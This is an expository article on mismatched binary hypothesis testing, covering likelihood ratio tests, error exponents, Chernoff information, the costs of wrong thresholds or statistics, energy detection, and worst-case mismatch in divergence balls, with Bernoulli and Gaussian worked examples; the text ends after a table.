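# Mismatched hypothesis testing and its use as a model of machine learning failures

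## Deciding between two known distributions

Hypothesis testing in statistics means choosing between rival explanations of how data arose. In the simplest case there are two explanations, each a complete probability distribution, and the task is to decide which one produced the observations. *Mismatched Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas, 2021) lists classification, model selection, discrimination and signal detection as names for the problem in different fields. When both distributions are known exactly, the theory gives the best possible test and the rate at which its error probabilities fall as data accumulate.

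Mismatched hypothesis testing drops the assumption that the two distributions are known exactly. The test still uses two distributions, but the data come from different ones. A classifier trained on one body of data and applied to another is in a similar position, so the theory is a candidate model for some failures of machine learning. The exact, or matched, case comes first because losses from mismatch are measured against it.

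### Two errors and the best test

A hypothesis here is the claim that a particular distribution produced the data, P0 under the first hypothesis and P1 under the second. The observations x1, …, xn are independent draws from one of the two distributions and take values in a finite set. In the example used throughout, each observation is 0 or 1, and the probability of a 1 is 0.1 under P0 and 0.8 under P1. These are Bernoulli distributions, written Bern(0.1) and Bern(0.8). Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas (2020) use the same pair in the worked example in *Error Exponents of Mismatched Likelihood Ratio Testing*.

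A test is a rule that assigns every possible data sequence to one of the two hypotheses. A type I error is choosing P1 when P0 is true, and a type II error is choosing P0 when P1 is true. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), the statisticians Neyman and Pearson compared these errors to a court convicting an innocent man or acquitting a guilty one. Which error is worse depends on the consequences, and they left that judgement to the investigator. They viewed a test as a rule of behaviour that keeps mistakes rare in the long run but does not reveal whether a hypothesis is true in a given case.

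Either error is easy to reduce alone. A test that hardly ever chooses P1 hardly ever commits a type I error, but it misses most cases in which P1 is true. The useful question is therefore which test has the smallest type II error among all those whose type I error stays below a stated level. Neyman and Pearson's answer is the likelihood ratio test, which compares the probabilities that the two distributions give to the data. With logarithms, so that the contributions of separate observations add up, the rule is:

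choose P1 when (1/n) Σ log(P1(xi)/P0(xi)) ≥ γ

The number γ is the threshold. Raising it makes type I errors rarer and type II errors more common.

To prove that the likelihood ratio test is optimal, let A be the set of sequences for which it chooses P1, and let B be the same set for any rival test with equal type I error. Because the type I errors are equal, A and B have the same probability under P0, and they still do after the sequences they share are removed from both. The ratio P1/P0 is at or above the cut-off for every sequence left in A and below it for every sequence left in B, so what remains of A has at least as much probability under P1 as what remains of B. The likelihood ratio test therefore detects P1 at least as often as its rival, which means its type II error is no larger.

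In the example, each 1 in the data adds log 8 ≈ 2.079 to the sum and each 0 adds log(2/9) ≈ −1.504. At threshold zero, the two balance when the share of 1s is 1.504/(1.504 + 2.079) ≈ 0.420, so the test selects Bern(0.8) if more than about 42% of the observations are 1s. This rule selects whichever distribution gives the data the higher probability, which minimises the average error when the hypotheses are equally likely beforehand.

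### Relative entropy and Sanov's theorem

How small are the errors? An exact answer requires a sum over many sequences, but a good approximation needs only one quantity. The relative entropy of P with respect to Q, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

The relative entropy D(P‖Q) is the average, over data from P, of the log ratio in favour of P. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is never negative and equals zero only when P and Q coincide, so it behaves somewhat like a distance, though the order of its arguments matters. In the example, each observation from P0 supplies on average D(P0‖P1) ≈ 1.146 nats of evidence for P0, and each observation from P1 supplies on average D(P1‖P0) ≈ 1.363 nats for P1.

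The second ingredient is the type of a sequence, which is its empirical distribution, or the proportion of each symbol in the data. The term is unrelated to type I and type II errors. The textbook *Elements of Information Theory* (Cover and Thomas, 2006) gives the example 11321, whose type is 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5 for the symbols 1, 2 and 3. Twenty different five-symbol sequences share this type. For zeros and ones, the type is the share of ones.

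Types are useful because there are few of them. Twenty binary observations can form 1,048,576 sequences but only 21 types. In general, the number of sequences grows exponentially with n, while the number of types grows no faster than a power of n + 1. All sequences of one type T have the same probability under a distribution P, namely exp(−n[H(T) + D(T‖P)]), where H(T) is the entropy of T, a measure of its spread. About exp(nH(T)) sequences have that type. Multiplying this number by the probability of each sequence cancels the entropy term, so the probability of seeing type T is roughly exp(−nD(T‖P)).

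Sanov's theorem extends this from one type to a set of them. Suppose that the data come from P and that E is a set of distributions, such as all those with more than 42% ones. Then

Pr(type of the data lies in E) ≈ exp(−n · min D(Q‖P)), with the minimum over all Q in E

In words, when something improbable happens, it almost always happens in the least improbable way. The set E may contain many types, but too few to offset an exponential difference in probability, so the type closest to P determines the rate. The sign ≈ refers to this rate, meaning that the logarithm of the left side, divided by n, converges to minus the minimum. The theorem needs a mild condition on E, which the half-spaces in likelihood ratio tests satisfy. Cover and Thomas note that the argument extends to continuous distributions if their range is divided into cells.

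### The two error exponents

The likelihood ratio test depends on the data only through their type T, because the average log ratio equals D(T‖P0) − D(T‖P1). The test measures how far the data lie from each distribution and compares the difference with γ. This difference is linear in T, so the boundary between the two decisions is a flat surface in the space of distributions. For any sensible γ, P0 and P1 lie on opposite sides of it.

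A type I error happens when data from P0 land on the far side of this boundary. By Sanov's theorem its probability shrinks roughly as exp(−nE0), and a type II error shrinks as exp(−nE1), with

E0 = min D(Q‖P0) over all Q with D(Q‖P0) − D(Q‖P1) ≥ γ

E1 = min D(Q‖P1) over all Q with D(Q‖P0) − D(Q‖P1) ≤ γ

These are the error exponents. Each is the relative entropy from the boundary's nearest point to the distribution that produced the data.

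Lagrange's method finds that nearest point. Minimising D(Q‖P0) while the average of log(P1/P0) under Q stays at γ requires log(Q(x)/P0(x)) to equal λ log(P1(x)/P0(x)) plus a constant, for every x and some number λ. Solving for Q gives

Qλ(x) = P0(x)^(1−λ) P1(x)^λ / Σ P0(a)^(1−λ) P1(a)^λ

where the sum runs over all symbols a and makes the probabilities add to one. This is a tilted distribution. As λ runs from 0 to 1, Qλ traces a curve from P0 to P1, and the boundary cuts the curve at one point. Minimising D(Q‖P1) on the same boundary leads to the same point, so in the matched case both errors occur in the same typical way: the data look like a sample from Qλ. Blahut (1974), in *Hypothesis Testing and Information Theory*, describes the minimising distribution as lying, in a sense, "between" the other two.

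Since Qλ sits on the boundary, E0 − E1 = γ. Raising the threshold increases the type I exponent and decreases the type II exponent. Useful thresholds lie between −D(P0‖P1) and D(P1‖P0); beyond either end, one of the errors no longer vanishes exponentially. Inside this range, no other test does better on both exponents at once. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Hypothesis testing asymptotics I* credit this result to Hoeffding (1965) and Blahut.

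If each hypothesis has a fixed prior probability, the average error shrinks at the slower of the two rates, min(E0, E1). The best choice makes them equal, which means γ = 0. The common value is the Chernoff information:

C(P0, P1) = −min log Σ P0(x)^(1−λ) P1(x)^λ, with the minimum over λ between 0 and 1

The formula goes back to *A Measure of Asymptotic Efficiency for Tests of a Hypothesis* (Chernoff, 1952), which showed that the chance of a sum of n independent terms falling on the wrong side of a cut-off behaves roughly like m^n, where m is the minimum of a moment generating function. When the terms are log-likelihood ratios and the cut-off is zero, that function is the sum inside the logarithm above.

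For Bern(0.1) and Bern(0.8), the boundary is the single point 0.420, so the nearest distribution is Bern(0.420), with λ ≈ 0.523. Its relative entropy to either hypothesis is about 0.347 nats. This is the value of both error exponents and of the Chernoff information. The corresponding m is about 0.707, so each further observation cuts the error by roughly 30%. With only two symbols, every distribution strictly between P0 and P1 lies on the tilted curve, but with three or more, the boundary is a line or a higher-dimensional surface, and most of its points lie off the curve.

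### Twenty observations

With n = 20, a share of 0.420 is 8.4 ones, so the threshold-zero test chooses P1 when there are nine or more ones. Binomial sums give the exact errors for this cut-off and three others. The last column assumes equal priors.

| Choose P1 from | Type I error | Type II error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ones | 0.043 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.022 |
| 7 ones | 0.0024 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0012 |
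| 9 ones | 0.000060 | 0.00010 | 0.000081 |
| 11 ones | 7.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0026 | 0.0013 |

With a threshold of nine ones, the exponent gives an estimate of exp(−20 × 0.347) ≈ 0.00096 for both error probabilities. The true type I error is 16 times smaller and the true type II error about nine times smaller. The estimate is crude because exp(−nE) leaves out factors that vary more slowly than an exponential. Part of the type I gap arises because 20 observations cannot contain 8.4 ones, and the nearest fraction of ones that causes a type I error is 0.45. Using 0.45 in place of 0.420 lowers the type I estimate to 0.00030. Most of the remaining gap comes from exp(nH) overestimating the number of sequences with nine ones.

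Blahut proved that, at threshold zero, exp(−nE) is an upper bound on each error probability for every n, so the omitted factors can only reduce the error. Minus the logarithm of the average error, divided by n, approaches its limit of 0.347 slowly, from 0.471 at 20 observations to 0.377 at 100. Exponents are therefore better for comparing tests, or for judging how many more observations a harder problem requires, than for predicting an error probability when the sample is small.

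### Holding one error fixed

Many applications can tolerate a fixed rate of one type of error. A screening test, for example, may allow false alarms in 5% of healthy cases while keeping misses as rare as possible. In Stein's regime, the type I error must stay below a fixed level ε, and the type II error shrinks as fast as this constraint allows. The best exponent for the type II error is D(P0‖P1), a result known as Stein's lemma or the Chernoff–Stein lemma.

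This is because, by the law of large numbers, the average log ratio under P0 converges to −D(P0‖P1). A threshold slightly above that limit keeps the type I error within bounds and puts the decision boundary close to P0. A type II error then requires data from P1 to look like data from P0, and the probability of that decays with exponent D(P0‖P1). The level ε affects the gap between the threshold and the limit, which is of order 1/√n, but not the exponent. The lemma gives relative entropy a concrete meaning as an error exponent, and *A doubly composite Chernoff–Stein lemma and its applications* (2025) extends it to hypotheses that contain many distributions.

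Allowing the type I error to stay constant raises the exponent in the example from 0.347 to 1.146, more than threefold. The MIT notes derive a rule of thumb from the lemma, which estimates the sample size by dividing the logarithm of 1/β by D(P0‖P1), where β is the desired type II error. The rule underestimates the number of observations needed when samples are small. The test in the five-ones row of the table meets a 5% limit on type I errors with a type II error of 1.4 × 10⁻⁸. The rule predicts that this takes 16 observations, but the test needs 20. The rule omits the effect of the gap of order 1/√n in the threshold, which here multiplies the type II error by a factor that grows like the exponential of √n.

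### When the test contains the wrong distributions

In all of this P0 and P1 play two parts. They produce the data, and they also appear in the formula that the test evaluates. Nothing in the mechanics of the test requires the two roles to coincide. Let P̂0 and P̂1 be the assumed distributions, the ones written into the test, while P0 and P1 remain the true distributions behind the data. The test now chooses the second hypothesis when

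D(T‖P̂0) − D(T‖P̂1) ≥ γ̂

where T is still the type of the observed data and γ̂ is the threshold that the user has set. Mismatch is any difference between the assumed and the true distributions while the test runs as if there were none.

Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas note that likelihood ratio tests, because they are simple, are used in practice even when the distributions are unknown. Composite and robust tests are designed to account for this uncertainty, whereas the mismatched likelihood ratio test has a boundary that depends only on P̂0, P̂1 and γ̂, whatever distribution the data come from. Sequential tests, which choose the number of observations as they go, also have a mismatched version.

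## Error rates when the assumed distributions are wrong

The true distributions do not affect the boundary of a mismatched test, but they determine how often the data fall on the wrong side of it. The error exponents therefore follow from the same geometry as in the matched case, except that the distance is measured from a true distribution to a boundary drawn for the assumed pair.

### The mismatched exponents

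A type I error occurs when data from P0 land in the region where the test chooses P1. Sanov's theorem applies to this region as it does to the matched one, so the error probability shrinks roughly as exp(−nÊ0). The type II error shrinks with an exponent Ê1 in the same way. Theorem 1 of Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas gives both:

Ê0 = min D(Q‖P0) over all Q with D(Q‖P̂0) − D(Q‖P̂1) ≥ γ̂

Ê1 = min D(Q‖P1) over all Q with D(Q‖P̂0) − D(Q‖P̂1) ≤ γ̂

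The assumed distributions P̂0 and P̂1 appear in the constraints but not in the quantities minimised. The type I exponent depends on P0 and on both assumed distributions, but not on P1. A poor choice of P̂1 can therefore move the decision boundary and raise the type I error, even if P̂0 is exactly right.

Lagrange's method again finds the nearest point. For the type I error it has the form

Q(x) = P0(x) (P̂1(x)/P̂0(x))^λ / Z0(λ), where Z0(λ) = Σ P0(a) (P̂1(a)/P̂0(a))^λ

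and λ is the non-negative number that puts Q on the boundary. For the type II error, P1 replaces P0 and the ratio is inverted. In the matched case the two nearest points coincide. Under mismatch they can differ, so the data that cause type I errors may look quite unlike the data that cause type II errors.

On the boundary, the average of log(P̂1/P̂0) under Q equals γ̂. Taking the logarithm of Q/P0 and averaging under Q therefore gives D(Q‖P0) = λγ̂ − log Z0(λ). The correct λ is also the one that maximises this expression, which leads to the dual formulas:

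Ê0 = max [λγ̂ − log Σ P0(x) (P̂1(x)/P̂0(x))^λ], over λ ≥ 0

Ê1 = max [−λγ̂ − log Σ P1(x) (P̂0(x)/P̂1(x))^λ], over λ ≥ 0

The dual form is easier to compute because it requires a search over one number instead of a whole distribution. It also gives a bound for every sample size. Let S be the sum of the assumed log ratios over the n observations. Whenever the test chooses P1, S is at least nγ̂, so exp(λ(S − nγ̂)) is at least 1. The type I error probability is therefore at most the average of this exponential under P0, which is exp(−n[λγ̂ − log Z0(λ)]). Choosing the best λ gives the bound exp(−nÊ0). *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2019) uses the same bound for a detector that compares an arbitrary statistic with a threshold, which is valid because the argument doesn't require the statistic to be a log-likelihood ratio.

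### When the error tends to one

The minimum defining Ê0 is zero if P0 itself lies in the region where the test chooses P1. Whether it does depends on the average assumed log ratio per observation, which is

μ0 = D(P0‖P̂0) − D(P0‖P̂1) under P0

μ1 = D(P1‖P̂0) − D(P1‖P̂1) under P1

Both error rates vanish exponentially if and only if μ0 < γ̂ < μ1. *Signal detection under mismatch* (Kazakos, 1982) gave a necessary and sufficient condition of this kind, written as an inequality between differences of divergences.

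If μ0 exceeds γ̂, the type I error probability tends to one, because the average log ratio converges to μ0, which is on the wrong side of the threshold. Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas prove this by bounding how far the observed share of each symbol is from its true probability. With k symbols, every share is within √(log n/n) of its true probability with probability at least 1 − 2k/n, and for large n all types that meet this bound fall in the wrong region. If μ0 = γ̂, the exponent is also zero, but the error probability tends to one half, because the average log ratio is about equally likely to fall on either side of the threshold.

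The drift is the average log ratio, with its sign chosen so that positive values favour the true hypothesis. It equals −μ0 under P0 and μ1 under P1. If the drift is negative and the threshold is zero, the error probability tends to one.

Changing the threshold γ̂ can make both errors vanish exponentially only if μ0 < μ1. Otherwise no γ̂ satisfies μ0 < γ̂ < μ1, and at least one error fails to vanish exponentially. A related limit appears in *Soft Covering via Hypothesis Testing* (Merhav, 2026), where a detector must decide whether a sequence consists of independent draws from a fixed distribution or is the noisy output of a channel fed from a random codebook, a list of exp(nR) possible inputs. As the rate R grows, the codebook's output becomes harder to distinguish from independent draws. With the correct channel model, no threshold makes both exponents positive once R exceeds the mutual information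 between the channel's input and output, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. Merhav shows that a wrong channel model shifts this critical rate and derives its new value.

### A wrong threshold

The Bernoulli test from the previous section assumes Bern(0.1) and Bern(0.8), and at threshold zero it chooses P1 when more than 42.0% of the observations are ones. Suppose P1 is Bern(0.8), as assumed, but P0 differs from Bern(0.1). The type II exponent stays at 0.347 because the cut-off and P1 are unchanged. The type I exponent is the relative entropy from Bern(0.420) to the true P0. The last two columns of the table give the best cut-off for the true pair and the exponent both errors would have at that cut-off.

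| True P0 | Drift under P0 | Type I exponent | Type I error, n = 20 | Best cut-off | Best exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern(0.05) | 1.325 | 0.607 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 36.0% | 0.457 |
| Bern(0.1) | 1.146 | 0.347 | 0.000060 | 42.0% | 0.347 |
| Bern(0.3) | 0.429 | 0.032 | 0.113 | 56.1% | 0.146 |
| Bern(0.45) | −0.109 | 0 | 0.586 | 63.7% | 0.071 |

When the true distribution is Bern(0.3) instead of Bern(0.1), the type I exponent falls from 0.347 to about 0.032, so the test needs roughly eleven times as many observations to reduce this error by a similar amount. Part of the loss is unavoidable because Bern(0.3) is closer to Bern(0.8), and even a test designed for the true pair reaches an exponent of only 0.146. The rest comes from the threshold. Raising γ̂ from 0 to about 0.506 moves the cut-off to 56.1% and achieves the full 0.146. At 20 observations, the test then requires twelve ones instead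 of nine. This lowers the type I error from 0.113 to 0.0051 and raises the type II error from 0.00010 to 0.0100, so the average error falls from 0.057 to 0.0076.

Bern(0.45) lies beyond the 42.0% cut-off, so the drift is negative. The type I error is about 0.59 with 20 observations, 0.76 with 100 and 0.97 with 1,000, so collecting more data makes the results worse. Changing the cut-off to 63.7% repairs this test too, and both errors then fall to zero with exponent 0.071.

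The first row shows that mismatch can make an error rate lower than the user expects. If P0 is Bern(0.05), typical data lie further from the boundary, so the type I error is smaller. The test is still not the best one for the true pair, because its average error has exponent 0.347, the smaller of its two exponents, and a lower cut-off would raise this to 0.457.

A new threshold repairs the test completely in every row because the assumed and true log ratios rank all sequences in the same order, so only the threshold differs. With only two symbols, the log ratio of any pair of distributions depends on the data only through the share of ones. The two rankings must therefore be the same or, if the assumed pair is the wrong way round, exactly reversed.

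With more than two symbols the same ranking requires a special relation between the pairs. Suppose that both assumed distributions are tilted with respect to the true pair:

P̂0 ∝ P0^(1−a) P1^a and P̂1 ∝ P0^(1−b) P1^b

Dividing one by the other and taking logarithms gives

log(P̂1/P̂0) = (b − a) log(P1/P0) + c

where c is a constant that comes from the normalisation. If b is greater than a, the assumed log ratio is a stretched and shifted copy of the true one. The mismatched test with threshold γ̂ = (b − a)γ + c then makes exactly the same decisions as the matched test with threshold γ. This is the content of a remark by Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas, who note that a mismatched test with a tilted pair can achieve the optimal trade-off but needs a different threshold to do so. The algebra also shows when no adjustment is necessary. If c is zero and the appropriate threshold is zero, the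 user can exaggerate or understate every piece of evidence by the same factor without changing a single decision.

### A wrong statistic

If the assumed log-likelihood ratio is not a positive multiple of the true one plus a constant, the mismatched test's decision boundary is not parallel to the correct one. Changing the threshold γ̂ shifts the mismatched boundary without rotating it, so the two never coincide. Both error probabilities may still decay exponentially, but more slowly than with the correct test.

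Two correlated measurements illustrate this. Each observation is now a pair (x1, x2) with a Gaussian distribution. The means are (0, 0) under P0 and (1, 0) under P1. Under both hypotheses the coordinates have variance 1 and correlation 0.9. The user has the right means and variances but assumes that the coordinates are uncorrelated. The assumed and the true log ratios are then

assumed: x1 − 0.5

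true: (x1 − 0.9x2 − 0.5)/0.19

The assumed likelihood ratio ignores x2 because x2 has the same mean under both hypotheses and would contain no information if it were uncorrelated with x1. In fact, x2 predicts most of the noise in x1, so subtracting 0.9x2 from x1 cuts the variance from 1 to 0.19 while leaving the difference between the means at 1.

The separation d is the difference between the means of the statistic under the two hypotheses, divided by its standard deviation. It equals 1 for the assumed statistic and 1/√0.19 ≈ 2.29 for the true one. With the cut-off halfway between the means, each error probability after n observations is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds √n·d/2. This probability shrinks exponentially in n with exponent d²/8, which is 0.125 for the mismatched test and 0.658 for the matched one. With 20 observations, the error probability is 0.013 for the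 mismatched test and about 1.45 × 10⁻⁷ for the matched one. The mismatched test would need about 105 observations to do as well as the matched test with 20.

Changing the threshold does not recover the difference. If the user moves the threshold on the average of x1 to t, between 0 and 1, the two exponents become t²/2 and (1 − t)²/2. The smaller exponent is largest at t = 0.5, the original threshold. The user also cannot detect the problem from the drift, which is 0.5 under both hypotheses.

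When the test makes an error, the sample averages are typically close to the nearest point on the boundary. In the matched case, this point is (0.5, 0) for both kinds of error. In the mismatched case, it is near (0.5, 0.45) for data from P0, because noise that pushes x1 up also pushes x2 up, and near (0.5, −0.45) for data from P1. The average of x2 would easily separate these two groups, but the mismatched test does not use it.

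This error would also be hard to notice. Under the assumed model, the separation is 1 and the predicted exponent is 0.125, and the test achieves exactly that exponent. A user who compares observed error rates with predicted ones therefore finds perfect agreement. The Bernoulli test with Bern(0.3), by contrast, makes far more type I errors than its model predicts. A good match between predicted and actual error rates is no evidence that the test uses the right statistic.

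A wrong threshold is usually much easier to fix than a wrong statistic. The threshold is a single number, and a user with labelled data from the true distributions can set it by counting errors, without knowing P0 or P1. Fixing the statistic requires learning how the two true distributions differ across all possible observations.

### Mismatch with a fixed type I error

Stein's regime, which holds the type I error below a fixed level ε, needs a different threshold under mismatch. Any threshold that stays below μ0 by a fixed margin makes the type I error tend to one, so the lowest usable threshold lies just above μ0. In the form of Theorem 2 of Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas, it is approximately

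γ̂ = μ0 + z √(V/n)

where V is the variance of the assumed log ratio under P0, and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability ε, about 1.645 for 5%. The type II exponent is then

min D(Q‖P1) over all Q with D(Q‖P̂0) − D(Q‖P̂1) ≤ μ0

P0 satisfies this constraint with equality, so the minimum cannot exceed D(P0‖P1), the matched value from Stein's lemma. The two are equal if the assumed pair is tilted with respect to the true pair in the right order. In the Gaussian example, the minimum is 0.5 and the matched value is 2.63.

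The formula for the threshold depends on the true P0 through μ0 and V. A user who trusts the assumed model would instead set the threshold just above −D(P̂0‖P̂1), which puts the boundary close to P̂0 and leaves little room for mismatch. The test in the previous section that chose P1 from five ones out of 20 had a type I error of 0.043 under the assumed Bern(0.1), but 0.76 if P0 is really Bern(0.3). With 100 observations, a 5% test built for Bern(0.1) chooses P1 from 16 ones, and its type I error under Bern(0.3) is more than 0.999. Even if the true P0 is Bern(0.11), the type I error approaches one, though this takes many more observations.

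A mismatch in the other direction reduces type I errors but allows more type II errors than necessary. If P0 is Bern(0.05), the type I error vanishes instead of staying near 5%, but the type II exponent is 1.146 when 1.342 was achievable. Since μ0 and V depend on P0 but not P1, data known to come from P0 are enough to set the threshold correctly. A screening programme could set its threshold using measurements from healthy people alone, although it would need cases of the disease to estimate how many it misses.

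### The best threshold for a given statistic

With fixed prior probabilities, the average error again shrinks at the rate min(Ê0, Ê1). Lee and Sung (2012), in *Generalized Chernoff Information for Mismatched Bayesian Detection*, asked how large this rate can become if the assumed distributions stay as they are and only the threshold changes. Their generalised Chernoff information is the answer:

max over γ̂ of min(Ê0(γ̂), Ê1(γ̂))

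Raising the threshold never lowers Ê0 or raises Ê1, so the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal. Lee and Sung call this an equalizer rule. In the matched case, the two are equal at threshold zero, but under mismatch they can be equal at a different threshold. For the Bernoulli test with a true P0 of Bern(0.3), that threshold is γ̂ ≈ 0.506.

To find the crossing point in general, define two functions of a real number u:

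Λ0(u) = log Σ P0(x) (P̂1(x)/P̂0(x))^u

Λ1(u) = log Σ P1(x) (P̂1(x)/P̂0(x))^u

Λ0 and Λ1 are both convex, and the dual formulas can be read from their graphs. A line of slope γ̂ that touches Λ0 from below meets the vertical axis at −Ê0, and a line of the same slope that touches Λ1 from below meets it at −Ê1. The exponents are equal when the two lines coincide. The best threshold is therefore the slope of the line that touches both curves, and the generalised Chernoff information is how far below the origin this line crosses the vertical axis. Finding the line numerically means solving two equations for the two points of contact, one matching the slopes and the other the intercepts.

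When the assumed distributions are correct, Λ1(u) equals Λ0(u + 1), so one curve is the other shifted horizontally by one. The common tangent is then horizontal, the best threshold is zero, and the result is the ordinary Chernoff information. Like Chernoff information, the generalised quantity is never negative and does not change if the hypotheses are swapped along with their assumed distributions.

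Threshold zero can be optimal under mismatch, although Lee and Sung remark that it is always suboptimal. In the example with two correlated measurements, symmetry makes the exponents equal at threshold zero, so the test achieves the generalised Chernoff information of 0.125 without any adjustment to the threshold. The Chernoff information of the true pair is 0.658, and the difference between the two values is the part of the loss due to the statistic.

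### Energy detection

Some mismatch is deliberate, since a user may choose a detector that is simpler than the true likelihood ratio test. *Optimal Correlators and Waveforms for Mismatched Detection* (Merhav, 2022) studies detectors that correlate the received data with a waveform when the signal is partly random and not Gaussian. Lee and Sung's application is the energy detector, which decides whether a random signal is present in noise by summing the squares of the received samples.

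The energy detector is the correct likelihood ratio test if both signal and noise consist of independent Gaussian samples. Real signals are often correlated over time, and the optimal detector then requires the correlations and a number of operations that grows with the square of the sample size. Using the energy detector instead is equivalent to testing with an assumed P̂1 that has the right signal power but no correlation. Lee and Sung define their functions as limits over long sequences, so their method covers such dependent observations.

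*The Bahadur Efficiency for Energy Detection of Stationary Gaussian Processes*, a companion paper by Lee and Sung, gives closed formulas for a case in which every two signal samples have the same correlation ρ. When noise power and signal power are both 1 and ρ = 0.5, a detector with threshold zero reports a signal if the average squared sample exceeds 1.386, and its average error has an exponent of only about 0.0015. The best threshold is slightly negative, which lowers the cut-off to 1.216 and raises the exponent to about 0.0103, the same as the optimal detector's. Moving the cut-off reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of almost seven.

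The loss at threshold zero occurs because an equally correlated signal contains a component common to all samples. With ρ = 0.5, this component accounts for half of the signal power on average, but it is a single random draw, and the chance that it is close to zero does not shrink exponentially with the number of samples. When it is close to zero, the power of the received samples is about 1.5 instead of the 2 that the detector is designed for, and 1.5 is too close to the cut-off of 1.386. The rest of the signal is independent across samples, so energy is the right statistic for it, and a new threshold removes the whole loss in the exponent. In simulations with the same values and up to 400 samples, Lee and Sung found that the error of the energy detector with the best threshold fell at the same rate as that of the optimal detector, while threshold zero did worse.

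The 2012 letter considers a Gauss–Markov signal, in which the correlation between samples fades with the time between them. Energy is no longer exactly the right statistic for this signal, but in the numerical results the exponent is close to the Chernoff information when the threshold is optimal. A threshold of zero causes a noticeable loss when the correlation is strong. Lee and Sung also proved that the best threshold for an energy detector that ignores correlation favours the hypothesis that a signal is present, whatever form the correlation takes. The remaining loss is greater when the signal is weak compared with the noise.

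## How much a small mismatch costs

The formulas for the mismatched exponents contain the true distributions, which the user of a test rarely knows. Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas assume only that a number r limits how far each true distribution can be from the assumed one, and they calculate the lowest exponent this allows. For small mismatch, their answer depends only on the assumed distributions, the threshold and r.

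### The worst case in a divergence ball

The divergence ball of radius r around P̂0 contains every distribution P with D(P̂0‖P) ≤ r. If the user knows only that P0 lies in this ball, the guaranteed type I exponent is

min D(Q‖P0), over all P0 with D(P̂0‖P0) ≤ r and all Q with D(Q‖P̂0) − D(Q‖P̂1) ≥ γ̂

This is the smallest relative entropy between a distribution in the ball and one in the region where the test chooses P1. The type II exponent has the same form, with a ball around P̂1, and can be minimised separately.

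The minimisation is convex, so standard software can solve it. The worst P0 is a mixture βQ + (1 − β)P̂0, where Q is the nearest point on the boundary and β lies between 0 and 1. Under this mixture, a fraction β of the observations would come from Q, the distribution that the data typically resemble when the test makes a type I error. If the ball is large enough to reach the boundary, the guaranteed exponent is zero.

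### The square-root law

For small r, Theorem 3 of Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas replaces the minimisation with a formula:

worst-case exponent = E − √(rθ) + o(√r)

Here E is the exponent without mismatch, θ is the sensitivity, and o(√r) is a remainder that becomes negligible compared with √r. The threshold must lie between −D(P̂0‖P̂1) and D(P̂1‖P̂0). To derive the type I version, let δ(x) = P0(x) − P̂0(x) be the change in the probability of symbol x. These changes sum to zero.

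The derivation starts with the effect of δ on the exponent, which is the minimum of D(Q‖P0) over Q. A change in P0 also moves the minimising Q, but near a minimum a small movement of Q has no first-order effect. This is the envelope theorem. It allows us to differentiate D(Q‖P0) while holding Q at the tilted distribution Qλ of the matched case. The derivative with respect to P0(x) is −Qλ(x)/P̂0(x), so

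Ê0 ≈ E0 − Σ δ(x) Qλ(x)/P̂0(x)

The next step approximates the divergence. Expanding the logarithm in D(P̂0‖P0) gives a first-order term −Σ δ(x), which is zero, and the second-order term remains:

D(P̂0‖P0) ≈ ½ Σ δ(x)²/P̂0(x)

It remains to find the largest loss when this quadratic expression is at most r. Because the changes add up to zero, the loss also equals Σ δ(x)(Qλ(x) − P̂0(x))/P̂0(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at most

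√(Σ δ(x)²/P̂0(x)) · √(Σ (Qλ(x) − P̂0(x))²/P̂0(x))

The first factor is at most √(2r). The sum in the second factor is the chi-squared distance of Qλ from P̂0, written χ². The loss reaches the bound when δ is proportional to Qλ − P̂0, which is again a mixture of P̂0 with the boundary distribution. The largest loss is therefore √(2rχ²), and

θ0 = 2 Σ (Qλ(x) − P̂0(x))²/P̂0(x)

For the type II sensitivity θ1, P̂1 replaces P̂0. The sensitivity is large if the data that cause errors contain many symbols that have low probability under the assumed distribution.

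Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas first proved this law in 2020 for relative entropy. Their later version also covers the Rényi divergences, a family indexed by an order α, and other smooth divergences. Near the centre of the ball, each of these is a constant α times the same quadratic expression, so the factor 2 in θ becomes 2/α. The same r then allows a different amount of mismatch for each α, so values of θ for different divergences are not directly comparable. The later version also derives laws of the same form for Hoeffding's test, which does not require knowing the second distribution, and for data that an adversary has altered.

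### Sensitivity and the threshold

Raising the threshold moves Qλ away from P̂0 and towards P̂1. Proposition 1 of Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas states that θ0 then never falls and θ1 never rises. The two are equal at λ = ½, the midpoint of the tilted curve. In the Bernoulli test that assumes Bern(0.1) and Bern(0.8), this corresponds to a cut-off of 40% ones, where both sensitivities are exactly 2. At the threshold-zero cut-off of 42.0%, θ0 is about 2.27 and θ1 about 1.81. (The paper gives 1.136 for θ0 in this example, which is the chi-squared distance without the factor of 2 in its own definition.)

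A small mismatch can remove most of the error exponent even when the sensitivity θ is low, because θ measures the absolute loss and the exponent itself may be small. With a cut-off of 20%, θ0 is only 0.22, but the type I exponent is only 0.044 without mismatch. A ball of radius 0.01 reduces it to 0.010, a loss of more than three quarters. With a cut-off of 42.0%, θ0 is ten times larger, but the same ball removes less than two fifths of the exponent. The proportional loss is most extreme in Stein's regime, where the boundary is next to P̂0.

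### The Bernoulli example

The table compares the square-root law with the exact worst case for the type I exponent at threshold zero. Without mismatch the exponent is 0.347. The last column shows how many observations the test needs for the same exponential reduction in error, relative to the number it needs without mismatch.

| Radius r | Worst true P0 | Approximate exponent | Exact exponent | Observations needed |
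|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Bern(0.114) | 0.300 | 0.302 | 1.15 times |
| 0.01 | Bern(0.148) | 0.197 | 0.215 | 1.61 times |
| 0.05 | Bern(0.220) | 0.010 | 0.099 | 3.50 times |

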